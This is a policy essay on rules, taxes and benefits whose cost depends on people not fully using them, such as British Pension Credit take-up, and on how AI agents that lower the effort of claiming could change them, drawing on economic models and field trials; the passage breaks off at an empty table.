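# Laws, taxes, tolls and benefits that depend on human friction, and what AI agents do to them

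## What it means for a rule to depend on friction

Some laws, taxes, tolls and benefits work as intended, or cost what they do, only because most people don't take the trouble to use them fully. One is Pension Credit, a British benefit that tops up a pensioner's income to a guaranteed weekly level. In the year to March 2024, that level was £201.05 for a single person and £306.85 for a couple, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025). Pensioners have to claim the benefit, and nearly two in five eligible families did not do so that year. The charity Age UK, in *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty*, estimates that they missed out on £2.1 billion, or about £50 a week for each family.

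In 2024 a second policy came to depend on those missing claims. The government had until then paid every pensioner household a Winter Fuel Payment of £200 or £300. To save money, it decided to pay only people on Pension Credit or a similar benefit. According to the BBC's *The winter fuel payment U-turn in numbers*, the change cut recipients from 10.8 million to 1.5 million and the annual bill from £1.9 billion to about £0.5 billion. But if a pensioner started claiming Pension Credit to keep the fuel payment, the state would have to pay both. Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, calculated the possible cost in LCP's *Surge in pension credit take-up could slash savings from Winter Fuel Payment*. About 800,000 people were missing out on Pension Credit worth an average of £2,200 a year. If one in four of them claimed, the state would pay £440 million in Pension Credit and £50 million in fuel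 payments, more than a third of the £1.4 billion it hoped to save. By the same arithmetic, if all 800,000 claimed, the state would pay £1.96 billion, more than the cut was meant to save.

The official estimate of a saving of about £1.3 billion assumed that Pension Credit take-up would rise by five percentage points, according to an answer by the pensions minister Torsten Bell, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2025). The think tank Resolution Foundation puts that rise at about 100,000 families in *Cold comfort*. The saving therefore depended on the great majority of eligible non-claimants continuing not to claim, which they did. The DWP's *Fresh drive to boost Pension Credit take-up* (2025) reports about 56,700 more awards in the year from late July 2024 than in the year before, despite the department's largest ever publicity campaign for the benefit and the fuel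 payment that now came with a successful claim.

### What friction consists of

Friction is the time, effort, knowledge and worry it takes to use a rule or plan around it, apart from any money charged. It affects benefits most visibly through take-up, the share of entitled people who claim. The DWP measures take-up both by people and by money, and the two can differ a good deal. In 2022/23, according to the DWP's *Income-related benefits*, 65% of those entitled to Pension Credit claimed it, but they drew 78% of the money available, so the average non-claimant was due only a little over half as much as the average claimant. Take-up also varies by region under identical rules. The DWP found that 71% of those entitled to Pension Credit claimed it in the North East of England and 55% in the South West.

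*Administrative Burden* (Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey, 2014) divides the friction that government imposes into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of autonomy that come with asking the state for something.

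Each of the three can be large enough to stop people. Surveys cited by Moynihan and colleagues found that 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a prominent American payment to low earners, did not know of it. Of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply, many because they disliked depending on handouts or did not want other shoppers to see them. According to Herd and Moynihan's book *Administrative Burden* (2018), complying with the US Treasury's paperwork alone takes taxpayers 6.7 billion hours a year.

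Universal programmes impose much less of this burden. Moynihan and colleagues report take-up near 100% for Social Security (the American state pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people), compared with roughly two-thirds for food stamps and 30% to 60% for unemployment insurance. Means-tested programmes have to establish who is eligible, and the procedures for doing so create the burden.

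An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan (2026) compare what agents can do with the three costs and find a matching ability for nearly every item. An agent can summarise the regulations, check a person's data against the entitlement rules and watch for new entitlements. It can write the application, attach the documents and keep track of deadlines. It can also handle the calls, rejections and repeated explanations that wear people down. Their definition of an agent is loose and includes ordinary chatbots with web search, so a surge they link to "agents" may just be people pasting a chatbot's letters into a web form. The British government's AI team starts from the same list of burdens and goes through them one at a time to find things an agent could do for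 citizens, as Matt Webb describes in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*.

Friction is wider than administrative burden, because it also covers the effort of getting round a rule. Avoidance means legally arranging one's affairs to pay less, for example by moving savings into a tax-free account. Evasion is illegal, as when a saver leaves interest off a tax return. A loophole is a way to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a shopper can buy a dress, wear it to a wedding and return it within the thirty days that the shop's returns policy allows. The shop can afford this policy because most shoppers never do this.

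### From trivial inconveniences to load-bearing friction

Outside public administration, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2009, when he warned readers to "beware trivial inconveniences". His main example was China's internet censorship, which anyone could get round with a free proxy and a few minutes of reading, but which worked because few people bothered. He also described mail-in rebates, where a shop advertises an $800 television with $200 back, knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. Alexander offered no single theory of why such small obstacles have such large effects, but Moynihan and colleagues supply part of one from behavioural economics. People overvalue their present situation, put off immediate burdens even when the later gain is much larger, and fail to decide when they have too many choices.

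Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* (2025) applies Alexander's observation to AI. It ranks activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Activities at 0 happen by default, those at 1 are legal and easy, and those at 2 are available but annoying. Higher levels are degrees of prohibition, up to physical impossibility. Moving an activity by one level can change its nature. The main example is American sports betting, which went from 2 to 1 when legal phone apps arrived, after which participation rose sharply. This is at best suggestive evidence of what friction does, because the apps came with heavy advertising, and nobody can tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

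Mowshowitz thinks friction is bad by default and would be glad for AI to do everyone's paperwork. But some friction is "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements depend on it. It may deter harmful acts, stop people from exploiting a generous offer at scale, make a signal hard enough to send that it means something, or ration something scarce. Lawsuits are one of the essay's examples. Filing one is slow and expensive, so many legal claims never reach a judge, and courts have enough staff for those that do. AI moves many such tasks from level 2 to level 1 or 0 for everyone at about the same time.

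### Five jobs that friction does

In public rules the load that friction bears comes down to five jobs.

- It selects claimants. A long form puts off some of the people who would gain little from a benefit.
- It holds down spending. The Winter Fuel saving of 2024 assumed that most of the pensioners missing out on Pension Credit would go on missing out.
- It keeps the number of requests within staff capacity. When Pension Credit claims surged after the Winter Fuel change, the queue reached 85,600 in December 2024, according to Quilter's *Pension credit applications fall as backlog stabilises*.
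- It limits avoidance. A toll brings in what it does partly because most drivers pay it and do not look for a free road on every trip.
- It makes coordination between competitors hard. Petrol stations that want to keep prices high without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion, must watch each other's prices constantly and answer every cut.

A single hurdle often does several of these at once, some of them badly. Defenders of hurdles most often cite selection, and economists have formally modelled when a pointless hurdle sorts people well. Some British evidence supports them. *Unclaimed Support* (2026), a study of British benefits from 2008 to 2023, found that eligible households with higher incomes and more education were less likely to claim. Pensioners who did not claim Pension Credit were also due less than those who did. But they were still due £50 a week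 on average in 2023/24, about a quarter of the income the state guaranteed a single pensioner, and it is hard to believe they stayed away because they did not need the money. Herd and Moynihan argue from American programmes that burdens fall hardest on those with the least education, money and help, who are often the people a programme is meant to reach.

Problems appear soonest where friction keeps demand within a service's capacity, because a queue forms within weeks, while budget problems take a year to show. Schmitz and colleagues call the AI version of this problem agentic flooding, an agent-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains the service.

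### A test for dependence

A rule depends on friction if it would no longer do its job at the same cost once every affected person knew it perfectly and acted on it without effort.

The old Winter Fuel Payment depended very little on friction. It was a flat sum for every pensioner household, most recipients got it without applying, and nobody can reach pension age sooner by planning. Perfect knowledge of the rules would have barely changed the £1.9 billion bill. Scotland's heating payments are similar. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) describes them as automatic, so most people don't need to apply.

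The 2024 version fails. Webb calculated that if every entitled pensioner had claimed, a measure meant to save £1.4 billion would have left the government about half a billion pounds worse off. Even an automatic payment depends on friction if people must first claim the benefit that triggers it.

After widespread criticism the government changed the rule again. Since the winter of 2025 it has paid all pensioners and, the BBC reports, taken the money back through the tax system from individuals with incomes of £35,000 and above. This version nearly passes. A pensioner a few pounds over the threshold could keep the payment by drawing slightly less from a private pension that year, but only people near the threshold could do this, and they would gain at most £300. Dependence on friction therefore comes in degrees, and the useful result is often a sum of money rather than a yes or no.

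Failing the test does not make a rule bad. Pension Credit fails it, since full take-up would have cost another £2.1 billion in 2023/24, but full take-up would also make it better at its job of keeping pensioners above a minimum income. The difficulty would be paying for it. *Missing Out 2025*, a report from the consultancy Policy in Practice, estimates that £24.1 billion in British income-related benefits and social tariffs (cheaper bills for poorer households) will go unclaimed in 2025/26. The estimate comes from a model, and the firm sells benefits calculators, but even half that amount would be a large sum for a treasury to find.

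The test also describes a limit that real agents may fall short of or overshoot. They may fall short because some friction is not effort: a person who is ashamed to take food stamps may still be ashamed when software fills in the form. They may overshoot because an agent can make applying effortless without giving applicants perfect knowledge of whether they qualify, so ineligible people apply as well. This happened to a small extent in the Pension Credit surge, when awards rose by 36% and rejections by 14%. Quilter attributes the rise in rejections to people applying on the off chance. The test leaves out these applications, which staff still have to read.

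### Designed, tolerated and unnoticed friction

Governments come to depend on friction in different ways, and a rule's history affects how the officials responsible for it will react when the friction disappears.

Sometimes officials create friction on purpose. Herd and Moynihan describe how the United States restricted visas for Jews trying to leave Germany in the 1930s. The law allowed some 26,000 German immigrants a year, but in 1930 the State Department told its consuls in Germany to issue no more than a tenth of that number. The consuls met that limit by requiring affidavits, police dossiers, military records and duplicate birth certificates, so nobody had to announce a ban. By 1943 the visa application form was four feet long. Moynihan and colleagues call this "hidden politics", since an official can present a new document requirement as a technical fix. They study Medicaid, the American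 health programme for the poor, in Wisconsin, where the burden of enrolling rose and fell with the political philosophy of three successive governors.

More often, officials know about the friction and leave it alone. Herd and Moynihan report that the tax authority already holds enough information to work out the bill for about 40% of American taxpayers and send it to them for approval. California ran a small scheme of this kind from 2005, and its users liked it. It did not spread, partly because Intuit, whose TurboTax earns money from the difficulty of filing, spent $13 million on federal lobbying against the idea. Schmitz and colleagues also note research showing that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that reduce take-up.

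Some friction goes unnoticed until it is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, a group blog had always accepted articles from readers by email but received few. When its founders opened a site where readers could post directly, the number of contributors surprised them. Readers objected that fear of rejection, not the bother of sending an email, had held people back, but that fear is friction too, and the founders had not known it was there. Legislators can overlook friction in the same way. They seldom cap the number of complaints or information requests one person may file, and they had no reason to while each took an evening to write.

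If officials designed the friction, somebody will be watching for its loss and will probably try to restore it, but friction that nobody noticed won't be in any forecast. Pension Credit falls in between. Since April 2022 the DWP has urged people to claim it through advertisements on television and in doctors' surgeries, yet two years later the estimated Winter Fuel saving depended on most of them not claiming.

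## What economic theory says effort does in a rule

Officials who run a benefit cannot see how much a person needs the money. They see a declared income, documents and the answers on a form, and people who are not especially poor can sometimes make themselves look poor. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) concluded that it can therefore be worthwhile for a government to make a benefit slightly worse, as long as the change bothers the intended recipients less than it bothers everybody else.

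### Ordeals

The basic case has two people. The state wants to help B, who earns a low wage. A earns twice as much an hour and pays for the help. The state can observe what people earn but not what they could earn, so A could work less, earn as little as B and collect the transfer. To prevent this, the state has to keep the transfer small enough that A would rather not cut back.

Suppose the state also limits claimants' earnings to slightly less than B would choose to earn. This barely hurts B, who is still close to B's best choice. It would hurt A much more, because posing as B already meant working far fewer hours than A would like. Posing as B is now less attractive, so the state can raise the transfer without drawing A in. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's numerical example, the limit cuts B's earnings from 4.375 to 3.6 and lets the transfer rise from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves B better off.

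An ordeal is a hurdle that demands effort from the applicant and gives the state nothing. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another, and applying lowers each one's well-being by 11 units. Only the needier applicant applies, and gains 89 units overall. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that the demeaning tests and tedious procedures in many welfare programmes might screen applicants in this way.

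The hurdle uses up 11 units of the needier applicant's well-being and denies the other applicant a payment worth 10 units, so it is worth having only if the money saved adds more than 21 units when spent another way. Giving that money to the needier applicant might well do this.

If an AI agent cut the effort for both applicants from 11 to 1.1, both would apply. The government could respond by making the form ten times as long. The effort would then be 11 again for applicants with agents, but 110 for anyone without one, which is more than the payment is worth even to the needier applicant.

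Ordeals work better when they are less of a burden to the people who gain more from the benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a rule under which Medicaid covered a girl with viral encephalitis only while she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. They thought the rule might still be efficient on average, because most seriously ill people want to be in hospital anyway and people with minor complaints do not. They make a similar case for requiring welfare claimants to do menial work, because someone with an undeclared job gives up much more to do it than someone with few other opportunities. AI agents cannot stay in hospital or do menial work for a claimant, so these requirements would still be a burden even if agents made paperwork effortless.

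The two economists thought their two-person examples probably overstated the gains, and that any workable set of restrictions would admit some impostors and exclude some of the people it was meant to help.

### When effort keeps out the wrong people

Whether a hurdle sorts people well depends on how burdensome it is for each group relative to what the benefit is worth to them. In an invented example, 2,000 people qualify for a £600 payment. It is worth the full £600 to 1,000 needy people, but only £300 to the other 1,000, who have more money already. In both groups, the burden of claiming is spread evenly across people, from nothing to the equivalent of £800. People claim if the burden is less than the payment is worth to them, so 750 of the needy people claim (600 out of every 800) and 375 of the others (300 out of every 800).

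Agents then cut everyone's effort to a tenth. The effort now costs nobody more than £80, so all 2,000 claim. If the government keeps the payment at £600, its bill rises from £675,000 to £1.2 million. If it keeps the old budget, each claimant gets £337.50 and the needy group receives a quarter less in total.

The result reverses if the forms are much harder for the needy, perhaps because they are ill, read poorly or have nobody to help them. If the effort of claiming costs needy people anything from nothing to £2,000, and the others at most £400, only 300 needy people claim, against 750 of the others. If everyone then claims through agents and the budget stays the same, the total paid to the needy group rises by three-quarters.

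| | Needy claimants | Other claimants | Payment each | Total bill | Needy group receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort, no agents | 750 | 375 | £600 | £675,000 | £450,000 |
| Equal effort, agents, same payment | 1,000 | 1,000 | £600 | £1,200,000 | £600,000 |
| Equal effort, agents, same budget | 1,000 | 1,000 | £337.50 | £675,000 | £337,500 |
| Effort harder for the needy, no agents | 300 | 750 | £600 | £630,000 | £180,000 |
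| Effort harder for the needy, agents, same budget | 1,000 | 1,000 | £315 | £630,000 | £315,000 |

The payment is worth twice as much to the needy as to others, so forms start to favour the wrong group once filling them in takes the needy more than twice as much effort.

Claimants care about the effort of claiming as well as the money. With equal effort and no agents, the 750 needy claimants spend effort worth £225,000 to collect £450,000, which leaves them £225,000 ahead. With agents and the same budget, all 1,000 spend £40,000 to collect £337,500, which leaves them £297,500 ahead. So the needy as a group gain from agents even where the forms had been sorting people in their favour. About 365 of them lose, because they had found the forms easy and now share the budget with more people.

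Agents would not have to be especially good for this to happen. If both groups face equal effort and the payment stays at £600, everyone claims once effort has fallen by five-eighths. The needy fare much worse if only the other group uses agents. With the budget unchanged, the payment then settles at about £437. All 1,000 of the others claim, but only about 546 of the needy do, and the needy receive about £238,000 in total, little more than half of what they got before.

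### Complexity as the price of accuracy

Most paperwork serves a purpose. Officials ask for bank statements, for example, to find out what is in the account. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, therefore treat complexity as a by-product of checking. In their model, a government with a fixed budget tries to get a minimum payment to as many poor people as possible. It chooses the size of the payment, the eligibility limit and how rigorously to check applicants. Each check gives a noisy reading of how much the applicant could earn. More checks reduce the noise but require more effort from the applicant.

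People in the model don't know whether they will succeed, so they weigh the chance of an award against the effort of applying. Someone indifferent to risk gains from applying if the chance of an award multiplied by the payment is greater than the monetary value of the effort. If the effort is equivalent to losing £150 and the payment is £600, applying is worthwhile for that person only if the chance is above 25%.

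The programme can then go wrong in three ways. Poor people may not apply, they may apply and be turned down, or people who are not poor may get the money. Kleven and Kopczuk's 2008 working paper cites an estimate that American disability benefits had a wrongful rejection rate of about 60% and a wrongful award rate of about 20%.

Kleven and Kopczuk prove that unless the budget is very small, or large enough to pay everyone, the best programme makes all three mistakes. The government could exclude everyone who is not poor by setting a strict limit, but its noisy checks would then also turn away many poor people. It does better with a generous limit, under which some better-off people formally qualify, and a laborious process that discourages most of them from applying. In the simulations, the effort of applying uses up 35% to 65% of the payment.

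That process also discourages some of the poor. In the model, checks can be less reliable for some people than for others, and the working paper mentions language barriers, unfamiliarity with the procedures and trouble understanding the formal requirements. Poor people who face these problems are less sure of an award, so they are the ones who decide not to apply. The government in the model accepts this because it counts only how many poor people it pays, and gives no weight to their effort or to the unfairness of paying some and missing others.

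The effect of agents in this model depends on whether the government reacts. In one programme the working paper simulates, people apply only if they have at least a 74% chance of an award. By the same formula, if applying took a tenth of the effort, the threshold would fall to about 11%. Everyone, poor or not, has a better than even chance of being accepted, so everyone would apply and the budget would run out.

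But the government could also respond to the lower effort by checking more. In that simulation, it could then check ten times as much while requiring the same effort from applicants as before. This would remove most of the noise, so the government could pay more of the poor and fewer of the others. This is the most hopeful prospect for agents in the economic theory, but it applies to complexity and not to ordeals, because in an ordeal only effort sorts applicants.

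The case for requiring more evidence depends on two assumptions. The first is that the additional evidence is still useful when agents prepare it. Schmitz and colleagues point out that agents may both make applying easier and increase its benefit, for instance by gathering every relevant document and wording a submission more persuasively. If all applications are equally persuasive, officials learn less from reading them. The second assumption is that checking costs the state nothing. Kleven and Kopczuk leave out the staff who read the evidence, and an office that received ten times as many documents would need many more people to read them, or software that its staff trust.

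### Why many loopholes stay unused

Taxpayers also compare the effort of avoiding tax with the gain, but here the effort protects revenue, and avoidance often needs someone else's cooperation. Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) describes how people find a gap between the economics of a deal and its legal treatment, then restructure the deal to save money while leaving the economics much the same. Fleischer thinks this is how the rich and well advised escape burdens that everyone else bears. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the article identifies five kinds of constraint on this technique: transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints.

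Schizer (2001), in *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning*, uses "frictions" to mean any constraint on tax planning outside tax law. This is broader than the effort discussed so far, because it includes obstacles that effort cannot remove. Schizer shows how much frictions matter by comparing two American rules.

Section 1259 of the US tax code targets investors who want to lock in a gain on their shares without selling and paying tax. They can do this with a contract that cancels out later changes in the share price. They owe the tax anyway if the contract removes too much of the risk, so they keep a little of it. In 2003, for example, the tax authority accepted a contract under which the investor would deliver between 80 and 100 shares, depending on the price.

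Congress enacted Section 1260 in 1999 with hedge funds in mind. These funds trade so often that their investors usually owe tax at the high rate for short-term gains. Banks offered contracts that paid whatever the fund earned, and an investor who held one for at least a year could pay the lower long-term rate. Section 1260 removes that advantage if the contract gives the investor "substantially all" of the fund's risk of loss and opportunity for gain.

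The two rules share their wording, and in theory investors can avoid either one by modestly changing the contract. Schizer found that investors commonly did this for section 1259 but rarely for section 1260, because securities dealers could not supply the contract needed to avoid section 1260. Schizer concludes that the tax law does not have to block a transaction that a friction already blocks.

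But such protection can weaken over time, even when taxpayers have only human advisers. Schizer (2002), in *Frictions and tax-advantaged hedge fund returns*, reports that investors turned to insurance and offshore corporations instead. Brennan and Schizer (2024), in *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps*, report that taxpayers had since found ways to plan around section 1260 itself, and that litigation worth billions of dollars was awaiting a decision. In almost 25 years, the government had issued no regulations on how closely a contract must track a fund for the section to apply.

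Gentry and Schizer's *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* also provides some direct evidence of non-tax costs. It examines 61 public offerings of one type of hedging security between 1993 and 2001, which raised $24 billion. It finds that non-tax costs discouraged investors from using these securities and help explain why many preferred private contracts with dealers.

Agents lower some of these frictions much more than others. Reading the code, comparing variants of a plan and drafting the papers are transaction costs, which software can cut directly. But an agent cannot sell a contract that no dealer can supply, remove the risk that an investor has to keep under section 1259, or stop a deal from looking bad in a company's published accounts. Professional constraints may also weaken, because an adviser who recommends an abusive scheme risks a licence and a reputation, and a taxpayer with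 an agent may not have an adviser. Agents therefore have the most effect on avoidance that people can do alone by choosing among options the law openly offers, such as which account to save in or which year to draw a pension.

Agents will also make closing loopholes one by one work less well. Brennan and Schizer explain that when Congress blocks a plan, some taxpayers give up and pay the tax, while others switch to a costlier variant that the new rule misses. If everyone switches, the government collects nothing extra and taxpayers waste more on planning. Agents make the variants cheaper to find and set up, so more taxpayers will switch.

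Brennan and Schizer allow that avoidance is sometimes useful. If the tax rate on some activity is 40% and tax planning brings it down to 25%, that is an improvement if 25% was the right rate. They would still prefer Congress to cut the rate, because planning uses up time and money. Agents would remove much of that waste, which weakens this objection, but the treasury would still lose the revenue.

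### Protections that rested on cost

In some areas legislators wrote no rule because the effort an activity required already limited it. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) calls this kind of limit a latent structural constraint. A fence is an explicit constraint, put up to keep people out, while a latent constraint arises as a by-product when existing technology leaves an activity too laborious to do widely.

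Surden's main example is court records. They were open to the public, and some contained social security numbers and financial details. But anyone who wanted this information had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did. When searchable records appeared on public websites, that protection disappeared, although no legislature had changed the law.

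Surden argues that people lost something very like a legal right. A right to be left alone in some respect means that others have a duty not to interfere. If cost keeps them from interfering just as reliably, the person is in much the same position. But a law deters many people and lets some through, because someone tempted to break it weighs the gain against the penalty and the chance of being caught. A cost barrier stops nearly everyone, but only while it lasts.

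Surden advises policymakers to work out which practical barriers a new technology lowers, what those barriers had been preventing, and whether a law should replace them before the technology spreads. Surden applies this to radio identification tags, which could let a stranger with a reader learn what is inside a closed briefcase. A new law can be more precise than the old barrier, which stopped harmless searches along with harmful ones. It may also be easier to pass, because its supporters can present it as continuing a protection people already had.

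The method applies well to AI agents, which make reading, drafting, filing and following up easier. Legislators could use it to look for activities that are legal and laborious but would be harmful if millions of people did them. It does not determine which interests deserve protection, which Surden treats as a policy question. Surden also concedes that it is often unclear whether policymakers meant to leave an interest without legal protection or never thought about it.

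Unclaimed benefits are hard to fit into this theory. The effort of claiming has protected the treasury much as paper files protected litigants, but it is hard to argue that the treasury loses a right when claiming becomes easier, because the law awarded the money to the claimant.

### Cheaper transactions and congested offices

Schmitz and colleagues briefly describe two recent papers that apply the idea of falling costs to AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues (2025) identify search, communication and contracting as the costs that agents may lower in markets. These costs also limit avoidance. A saver may not know where to find someone to take the other side of a tax-saving deal. An agent can search for willing parties, though it will find none if nobody can supply the contract.

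Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) theorise that removing friction with AI leads to a "congested bureaucracy". The worked example shows how this can happen even if the government is willing to pay every claim. Suppose the office has enough staff to decide 1,125 claims a year, the number it received when effort was equal and there were no agents. If 2,000 claims now arrive each year, 875 will be waiting at the end of the first year and 1,750 at the end of the second.

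Waiting then becomes the hurdle. Agents do not shorten the queue, and delay does the most harm to people who need the money soonest, so a queue may well sort people worse than the form did. Staff can take urgent cases first only if they can tell which ones are urgent, which is the problem Nichols and Zeckhauser started from.

### Numbers the models cannot supply

In these models, the quantities that decide the outcome are assumptions. Whether agents increase or reduce the money reaching the needy in the worked example depends on how hard each group finds the forms, and theory cannot establish how hard real people find a real form. Nichols and Zeckhauser measure need in units that nobody can observe, and they leave out the cost of administration. Fleischer, Schizer and Surden identify types of obstacle but give no general way to measure them. This literature cannot establish how much effort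 a working agent removes, who will use one or how quickly a government will respond. Tolls and prices need separate models, because a driver's best road and a firm's best price depend on what other drivers and firms choose.

The benefit models also share a questionable assumption, that people know a benefit exists and decide whether it is worth the trouble. Many people who miss out have never heard of the benefit or keep putting off the forms. Their failure to claim does not indicate how much they need the money, so the case for ordeals does not apply to them. Schmitz and colleagues accept that individuals rarely weigh up a benefit this way, but think the assumption often describes whole populations accurately. It may predict how many more people will claim when effort falls, but screening depends on which people they are, and researchers can find that out only by making claiming easier for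 some people and seeing who claims.

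## Trials and natural experiments that changed the effort of claiming

In a randomised trial, researchers help a random group of people claim a benefit and compare them with the rest. When a government makes a programme harder to use in one place, or from a certain date, economists can compare the people affected with others, in what they call a natural experiment. Studies of both kinds cover food stamps, tax credits, cash for poor families, disability benefits, health insurance and property tax. In some of them the hurdle kept out people with little need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected, and in others it kept out the poor and the less educated.

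### Letters and telephone help

Older Americans on food stamps receive about $1,500 a year on average, yet only 42% of those eligible were enrolled in 2012. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (*Take-Up and Targeting*, 2019) tested two ways of reaching the rest in a trial of 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not on food stamps. Most of them probably qualified, because the two programmes have similar income limits.

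A randomly chosen third of the participants were not contacted. Another third got a letter from the state telling them that they probably qualified, how much others typically received and which number to call. Those who did not call got a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The last third got almost the same letter and postcard, but the number belonged to Benefits Data Trust, a charity whose staff filled in the application over the telephone, advised on documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions.

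| Within nine months | No letter | Letter | Letter and telephone help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Share of those enrolled on the $16 minimum | 19% | 31% | 37% |

About 30% of people in each letter group called. Of the callers, 23% enrolled if they had to apply by themselves and 45% if the charity helped. Its staff spent 47 minutes on average with each caller who applied, while the whole application takes an estimated five hours. Some people had forgotten or overlooked the first letter. When the researchers left out the reminder postcard, enrolment in the group without help was 9.2% instead of 11.2%. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, so making it easier to claim did not attract unusually weak claims.

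Letters can prompt claims even from people who ignored an earlier one. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) describes mailings to 35,050 taxpayers who had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit despite an earlier notice. Their unclaimed credits totalled $26 million, or about $740 each. According to an earlier draft, *Why are Benefits Left on the Table*, 14% claimed after merely receiving another mailing. A simpler mailing raised this by 9 percentage points, and showing taxpayers how much money they could receive raised it by another 8. Attempts to reduce stigma made no substantial difference.

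An AI agent can simplify a letter and work out how much the recipient could claim. This trial suggests that agents could raise take-up noticeably without filling in any forms, at least among people who file tax returns.

### Who the extra claimants were

Food stamps pay more to people with less income, so the falling average benefit in the Pennsylvania table means that the extra claimants were better off. The averages imply that people who enrolled only because of the letter or the help received about $80 a month, compared with $146 for people who enrolled unprompted. Nearly half of the extra claimants in the group with telephone help got only the $16 minimum. They had used less health care the year before, had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language.

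The effort of applying had kept out people who needed the money less, but Finkelstein and Notowidigdo argue that this does not necessarily justify ordeals. If people judge correctly whether applying is worth the trouble, someone who enrols only because of a little help was nearly indifferent beforehand, so enrolling hardly improves their life, whether they are poor or not. The poorer person costs the state more, so on those assumptions it is better for a letter to attract people with less need.

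But the assumptions are hard to believe. A needier applicant could expect about $178 a month for three years, which is worth about $4,800 after allowing for a one in four chance of rejection. Five hours of paperwork, valued at twice the minimum wage, cost the applicant about $75. Someone who knew this would stay away only if avoiding the shame or unpleasantness of applying were worth about $4,700 to them. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think it more likely that people underestimate what they would get, and that the neediest underestimate it most. In that case, helping needy people to enrol benefits them greatly, and the trial would have done much more good if it had reached more of them.

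The 70% of people who never called had spent nearly twice as much on health care the year before as those who did ($13,656 against $7,316). They also had more chronic illnesses and would probably have been due slightly larger payments. Nearly all of them received a letter, since the post office returned fewer than 1% of those sent. An AI agent that waits for its user to ask about benefits would probably miss these people too.

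### Hurdles that kept out people with little to gain

Indonesia pays some of its poorest families about $130 a year for six years. To decide who qualifies, officials use about 30 visible signs, such as roof type and motorbike ownership, to estimate how much a family consumes. The estimate is rough, and even the very poorest families rarely have more than a 40% chance of qualifying.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of using this test in 400 villages. In half of them, officials followed their usual procedure of drawing up a list of possible recipients with village leaders, interviewing those people at home and enrolling everyone who passed. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the test, and officials then visited most of those who passed to check their answers. Applying cost a family about $1.70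 on average in time and travel.

Requiring that small effort directed the money to poorer families. Recipients consumed 21% less per person in the villages where families had to apply, and the very poorest were twice as likely to get the money there. One reason is that the officials' list left out many poor families. But Alatas and colleagues also worked out whom the test would have selected if officials had interviewed everyone, and the successful applicants were poorer than that group too. Families know things about their own poverty that the test does not measure, and their decision to apply revealed some of this.

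Better-off families stayed away mainly because they expected to fail. Before registration, facilitators had held village meetings to describe the kind of questions in the test and stress that the money was for the very poor. A family with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of success, which made applying worth less than $5 a year. Moving the registration site further away reduced applications from rich and poor alike, so a bigger hurdle did little to separate them.

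Alatas and colleagues estimate that, for the same budget, the application procedure reduced the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor people fall below the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more than the usual procedure did. About 40% of the very poorest families still did not apply.

Effortless claiming would do more damage here than in Pennsylvania. In the application villages, 38% of families applied. If software could have applied for everyone, the rest would have had no reason to hold back, and officials would have had to give an error-prone test to more than two and a half times as many families. Officials would also have learned nothing from a family's decision to apply. The required visit would prevent this because software cannot stand in line for anyone.

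Vouchers in western Kenya sorted people in a similar way. Health workers can give households free chlorine solution to treat their water, but some households accept it and never use it. Charging for it would reduce this waste but also deter people who are too poor to pay. Pascaline Dupas, Vivian Hoffman, Michael Kremer and Alix Peterson Zwane ran a trial that compared a subsidised price, free delivery and free vouchers that households had to redeem, as Hoffman explains in an article for the food-policy institute IFPRI. Redeeming a voucher takes a little effort, and people who do not intend to treat their water have no reason to bother. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it, and few of those that would have used it, according to J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*.

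### Hurdles that kept out the poor and less educated

The US Social Security Administration runs field offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when some of these offices closed. The number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by about 16%, while applications fell by only about 10%, so the people who gave up were more likely than other applicants to have qualified. The declines were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have deterred more people than the longer journey did.

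Massachusetts added a much smaller hurdle in 2010, when it stopped assigning health plans to poor people who qualified for subsidised insurance but had not picked a plan themselves. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025) that this extra step cut enrolment by a third and mostly kept out people who were young, healthy and poor. Keeping healthy people out saves the state little because they cost less to insure, though they may also value insurance less.

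| Study | Hurdle | Whom it kept out |
|---|---|---|
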